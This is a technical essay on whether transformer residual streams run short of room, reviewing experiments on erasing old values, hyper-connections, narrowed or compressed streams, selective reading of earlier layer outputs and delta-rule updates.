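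The model might also switch to a compact code, as the compressed sorting model did. Researchers should therefore locate each result by swapping its value between runs, separately at each width and layer. Shi and colleagues note that the directions of some crosscoder features drift between layers, so the comparison should use the old result's directions from just before its removal.

The last step would be to block the removal by subtracting the result that is no longer needed from the inputs of the components that erase it, while leaving it in the stream for all others. If the model reuses directions, later components should misread the new result, and the errors should be larger for pairs of results whose directions overlap more.

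### Why training might leave old values in place

To reuse directions, a transformer must learn both to erase the old variable and to write a new one in its place. If it learns to write the new variable before it learns to erase the old one, the components that read the new variable also pick up the old one. Learning to erase first reduces interference, but the freed space has no other use yet. Training could still develop both gradually, since partial erasure makes a partial overlap less harmful. But superposition is easier to learn. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that the interference between two stored features is their dot product, so training can reduce it by turning their directions slightly apart, which takes no extra heads or neurons. Dilution also needs no extra components if later layers write larger vectors anyway.

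Training may also do little to remove information just because it is useless. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small models to predict sequences, then trained them further with rewards that ignored part of what they had learned to track. In transformers trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the ignored information that still helped to predict the next token stayed more than 90% as readable as before, even when its share of the variation in the activations fell a thousandfold.

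Information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction needed became somewhat less readable during training. It nearly vanished only under strong weight decay over 50,000 steps. Because these changes occurred over training rather than from one layer to the next, they are only an analogy for erasure within the residual stream.

Recurrent networks lost more of this unneeded information than transformers did. A recurrent network has to carry everything it will need in one state, whereas a transformer can attend to earlier tokens and recompute a value. This may make a transformer's residual stream less crowded.

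A language model's input also doesn't always show whether a variable will still be needed. When Bogdan and Lindsey swapped the information about the previous character, the model changed its answer to "Who came after Alice?". The same kind of swap had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone on the list was tall. The stored information was therefore of no use for that question, but the model had processed the list before it reached the question.

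An attention head in layer 50 can fetch from an earlier token only what that token's stream still holds at layer 50. Clearing a value too early could therefore leave the model unable to answer a later question, while keeping it only adds some interference. A compiler doesn't face this problem, because it can determine where each variable is last used. Erasure should be safest for values that only the current token needs, such as partial results in a calculation, so these are probably the best place to look for reused directions.

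## What happens when the residual stream is made wider, narrower or selectively readable?

If transformers lack room in the residual stream, widening it should improve them even without extra computation, and narrowing it should harm them. In published experiments, widening does help, but severe narrowing does surprisingly little damage. Most of these experiments also change how layers connect or how easily the model trains, so extra room is rarely the only explanation for an improvement.

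A fair test of the prediction has to change how much the model can store for each token while keeping the attention heads and MLPs the same size. Ordinary scaling doesn't do this, because every component reads from and writes to the whole stream, and doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer. A model with four times as many weights would probably do better even if the narrower stream had plenty of room.

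### Several streams and one workspace

Hyper-connections make this possible. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, gave each token $n$ vectors of length $d$ instead of one. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix $X_l$, a layer updates them as follows:

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + b_l^\top F_l(a_l X_l).$$

The $n$ weights in $a_l$ combine the streams into one vector of length $d$. The attention or MLP layer $F_l$ processes this vector as usual, and the $n$ weights in $b_l$ determine how much of the result goes to each stream. The $n \times n$ matrix $M_l$ mixes the streams. The model learns all these weights and can adjust them for each token. With $n = 4$, a token carries $4d$ numbers, but $F_l$ does no more computation than before.

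Suppose one stream holds 3 along a direction $u$ and another holds 5. A layer with read weights $a = (1, 0)$ reads 3 and one with $a = (0, 1)$ reads 5, whereas a single ordinary stream would hold only the sum, 8. But a layer that uses variables from both streams has to combine them, so it also reads everything else they contain. The capacity limits for a single vector therefore still apply to the vector each layer reads.

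Zhu and colleagues trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter language model OLMo on 500 billion tokens:

| Connections | Validation loss | Average accuracy on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| Hyper, 1 stream | 2.819 | 62.3% |
| Hyper, 2 streams | 2.802 | 63.0% |
| Hyper, 4 streams | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| Hyper, 8 streams | 2.778 | 62.8% |

The one-stream version has learned connection strengths but no extra room, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so learned strengths alone don't explain the gain. The small difference between four and eight streams is what we'd expect if four already provide enough room.

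However, Zhu and colleagues designed hyper-connections to improve training, not to add storage. They wanted to avoid vanishing gradients without making the inputs of successive layers too similar, and those inputs did become less similar. Having several streams also lets layers work partly in parallel. *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, splits the existing stream into parts instead of widening it. It reports that this keeps some of the benefits and significantly outperforms ordinary residual connections. At least part of the gain from hyper-connections therefore probably comes from how the layers are connected rather than from the extra width.

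### What the mixing contributes

The mixing matrices are multiplied together across layers, which can make training unstable. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the combined matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times. The model's training loss jumped around step 12,000.

Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires $M_l$ to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. To obtain such a matrix, the model exponentiates a table of learned numbers and then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns. *cmHC* (2026) explains that the resulting matrix can't amplify a signal. Xie and colleagues report that mHC keeps the performance advantages of hyper-connections in large-scale training, and that using four streams adds 6.7% to training time.

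In an ablation of the original hyper-connections, learning the mixing matrix lowered the loss by 0.022 compared with keeping all the weights fixed. Learning the reading weights as well brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned writing weights brought it to 0.027.

The fixed version can't use its extra width, because its streams start as copies of the embedding and every layer adds the same output to each of them, so they stay identical. Learning $M_l$ lets the streams diverge, which makes the extra width usable, but it also lets the model shrink or discard what a stream holds. The test can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that mixing matters more than width.

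The Residual Matrix Transformer of Mak and Flanigan (2025), which Xie and colleagues mention, also widens the stream, by replacing its vector with an outer-product memory. Such a memory stores a vector $v$ under a key $k$ by adding the matrix $kv^\top$. Multiplying by $k^\top$ recovers $v$ if $k$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other keys. Hyper-connections have the same form, with $b_l$ as the key for writing and $a_l$ as the key for reading.

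### A test with images

The most direct test of residual-stream width comes from image generation. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image over many steps. In training, it receives a mixture $x_t = tx + (1-t)\epsilon$ of a clean image $x$ and noise $\epsilon$, and is trained to predict either the clean image or the velocity $v = x - \epsilon$. Each prediction determines the other, because $v = (x - x_t)/(1-t)$. Yet plain transformers that process images in 16 × 16 pixel patches succeed when trained to predict the clean image and fail when trained to predict the velocity.

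*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of room in the residual stream. A model that outputs the velocity has to reproduce the noise, so its stream must carry the noise from the first layer to the last. A patch has 768 colour values, and the stream in the main experiments is also 768 wide. Eight directions contain 90% of the variance of clean patches, but the velocity needs 668 directions for the same share, so carrying it would take up most of the stream.

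To test whether this spread matters, they applied a reversible transformation that gives clean patches equal variance in every direction. Clean-image prediction then failed almost as badly as velocity prediction.

If the stream's limited capacity is the problem, widening it should help velocity prediction much more than clean-image prediction. Liang and colleagues tested this with four-stream mHC, which added 1.3% more parameters and 2.4% more computation while keeping the depth and the width of every layer's computation fixed. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. They repeated the test using features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, instead of pixels.

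| Data | Prediction | FID with one stream | FID with four streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Clean image | 10.19 | 9.78 |
| Pixels | Velocity | 139.83 | 25.36 |
| DINOv2 features | Clean features | 5.50 | 3.93 |
| DINOv2 features | Velocity | 16.56 | 3.98 |

The results fit the prediction, even in a less obvious case. Clean DINOv2 features already spread 90% of their variance over 563 directions, and predicting them also benefited from the extra width. If the extra width had improved training in general, it should have helped clean-image prediction on pixels more than it did. However, that model already worked well, so it had less room to improve than one that failed completely.

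How the streams are used matters as well as how much they can hold. Liang and colleagues kept four streams but made each responsible for a quarter of the patch, which lowered the FID for velocity from 25.36 to 13.25. Removing the mixing and fixing the reading and writing weights after training lowered it to 11.50, and learning separate weights for each coordinate lowered it to 10.10. All these models carry the same number of values per patch. The gain can't depend on learned mixing, since the models without it did better.

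Another version kept a single stream but added the noisy input directly to the output, multiplied by a learned number that depends on $t$. The rest of the network then no longer had to carry the noise, and the FID fell to 9.99. This supports the idea that carrying noise causes the failure, but the shortcut also makes the velocity easier to learn. To separate the effect of extra width from that of the connections, researchers could split the original 768 dimensions into four smaller streams, as Frac-Connections does. If velocity prediction then worked as well as it does with mHC, the extra width wouldn't be the reason mHC helps.

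This result is probably the best evidence that a transformer can run short of room, but it comes from a task that requires the model to reproduce most of its input. A language model only has to predict the next token, so it can discard much of what it reads. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are short of room, and hyper-connections improve them far less.

### Narrowing the workspace

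Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, trained language models whose middle layers are narrower than the rest. They report that their design needs 22% less computation to reach the same loss. The design narrows the space the middle layers compute in but not the space that stores information, so the result doesn't show that the middle of a transformer has storage to spare.

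Each layer reads and writes only the first $d_l$ coordinates of the stream. The remaining coordinates bypass it unchanged, and the next layer that is wide enough can use them again. In the configuration Wu and colleagues chose, the narrowest layer is three quarters of the way through the model and has 30% of the baseline's width. In a model with 2 billion parameters and 40 layers, that means 480 dimensions instead of 1,600.

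To keep the number of parameters the same, the first and last layers have to be wider than the baseline's. The formula for the layer widths gives them roughly 3,100 dimensions. The stream is as wide as the widest layer, so this model can store almost twice as many numbers per token as the baseline.

The 22% is an estimate from curves fitted to models of several sizes. At equal parameter counts, the measured savings were between 2.5% and 4.6%. The loss was also slightly lower, at 2.726 instead of 2.751 for the 2-billion-parameter model.

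Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when the unused coordinates don't bypass the narrow layers. These models had about 500 million parameters:

| What wider layers receive in the missing coordinates | Loss |
|---|---|
| Constant-width baseline (none missing) | 3.138 |
| The old values, carried past the narrow layers | 3.099 |
| Zeros | 3.124 |
| Values computed from the narrow layer by a learned projection | 3.150 |

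When zeros replace the old values, all the information that later layers use has to pass through the narrow layers. This model still did slightly better than the baseline, which suggests that a narrower middle isn't very harmful. Carrying the old values past the narrow layers accounts for about two thirds of the full gain.

That could reflect the value of storage, but the bypass also gives gradients an uninterrupted path. The learned projection shows how much training can matter. In principle it can do at least as well as the version with zeros by setting its weights to zero, but it did worse by 0.026, about as much as the bypass gained over zeros. One way to isolate storage would be to pass the old values forward but block gradients from returning along the same path.

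### Narrowing the storage

The residual bottleneck model, or ResBM, does the opposite, combining wide computation inside each block with very little storage between blocks. It is designed for training one model across computers with slow connections between them. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) used a model with about 2 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and eight transformer blocks. At each of the seven boundaries between blocks, a small learned network compresses the stream to 32 numbers per token, and another expands it back to full width.

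After 26 billion training tokens, the compressed model, whose stream was less than 1% of the original width, had nearly the same perplexity as the original (21.77 compared with 21.75). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. However, Aboudib and colleagues trained the compressed model with an optimiser called Muon and the original with AdamW, a version of Adam. They found that Muon also makes the uncompressed model learn faster, so it may have hidden some of the damage from compression.

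A shorter experiment trained both models with AdamW. After 12 hours, the uncompressed model had a loss of 3.86 and the model compressed to 32 dimensions had a loss of 4.05, which is about 21% higher perplexity. Both processed tokens at about the same rate, so narrowing hurts early in training. The long runs suggest that this gap may shrink later, but they can't establish that because of the change of optimiser.

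Even so, 32 numbers are enough for a surprisingly good model. The compression networks are nonlinear, so they can pack several variables into codes that couldn't be read with a single dot product. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many variables an ordinary attention head or neuron could read from a 32-dimensional stream. It does suggest that each token needs to carry little information between blocks compared with the stream's capacity. A model with more blocks, or one trained for longer, might need to carry more.

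### Letting layers choose what to read

A layer doesn't need earlier outputs to be erased if it can leave them out when it reads. Attention residuals, a design from Kimi, keep the output of every earlier attention and MLP layer separate. Each new layer reads a weighted average of these outputs and the token embedding:

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot \hat{s}_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot \hat{s}_j}}.$$

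Here $s_i$ is an earlier output, $\hat{s}_i$ is its normalised version and $q$ is a vector that the layer learns. A layer that gives nearly all its weight to one output can read it with almost no interference from the others. However, each weight applies to a whole output, so a layer can't keep one variable in an output and leave out another.

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, made the choice finer by dividing the coordinates into several groups, called heads, with separate weights for each. A layer can then read some coordinates mainly from layer 3 and others mainly from layer 20. This adds no parameters, because the heads share out the entries of the existing vector $q$. They compared the methods on language models of three sizes, using eight heads in the two larger ones:

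| Parameters | Ordinary stream | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals | Multi-head version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.999 | 2.970 | 2.969 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.931 | 2.876 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 | 2.754 |

After 20,000 training steps with one random seed, selective reading had a lower validation loss than both the ordinary stream and hyper-connections at every size. But it is slower, because each layer has to fetch all the earlier outputs again. The largest multi-head model trained at 55% of the ordinary model's speed, so the ordinary model could have completed about 1.8 times as many steps in the same time. Luo and colleagues leave a comparison at equal computation to future work.

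Better gradient flow is a less obvious explanation here than for hyper-connections. In these experiments, $q$ starts at zero, so every earlier output initially gets the same weight. An equal average points in the same direction as the ordinary sum, and each layer normalises its input, so the model starts with essentially the same layer inputs as an ordinary transformer. The gain must come from learning unequal weights. Those weights could reduce interference or restore old outputs that newer ones have diluted, but they also change the gradients during training.

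The benefit of finer selection depended on the data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the single-head version achieved 96% of the multi-head version's gain, and using 16 heads halved the gain. On ordinary web text, the single-head version was worse than the ordinary model by 0.105, and the multi-head version beat it by 0.168. But those runs started with random values of $q$, so they didn't begin from the ordinary equal weighting.

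Luo and colleagues also added selective reading to an existing 8-billion-parameter model while leaving its normal stream intact. The new connections contributed nothing at first. After further training, the model scored 50.2% on a test of school maths problems, compared with 47.0% for a model given the same training without the new connections. Its score on difficult science questions also rose from 31.5% to 34.6%, but four other benchmarks showed no significant change. The gains suggest that re-reading old outputs can help even a model that learned to work without doing so. They don't show whether the ordinary stream had lost those outputs or just made them harder to use.

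### Building erasure into the update

Hyper-connections let a model erase a value without writing its negative, because the mixing matrix can reduce or remove what a stream holds. With two streams, for example, the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

discards everything in the first stream and replaces it with a copy of the second. No head or neuron has to read the old values first.

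mHC rules this matrix out, because its columns don't sum to 1. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that the average of the streams in mHC behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network. A value in that average disappears only if a layer writes its negative. Mixing can still remove differences between streams. If two streams hold 3 and 5 along $u$, a matrix whose entries are all ½ leaves 4 in both. The model can no longer tell which stream held which value, but the total of 8 remains.

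Mixing also acts on every direction in a stream at once, so it can't clear one variable without clearing the others. mHC reportedly keeps the gains of hyper-connections, so those gains probably don't come mainly from the ability to discard a whole stream.

*Deep Delta Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more targeted approach, using a delta rule to erase and write in the same residual update. The model still has to learn when and where to erase, but it doesn't need separate components to produce an exact negative of what they erase.

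An update that erases old values could improve performance even if the model didn't need the freed space. Removing a share $\beta$ of the old value also reduces the gradient that returns along that direction by the same share, which could make training easier or harder. A suitable control would write the same new values without subtracting the old ones. Researchers would need to run both versions at several widths, because if erasure helps by freeing space, its advantage should grow as the stream gets narrower.
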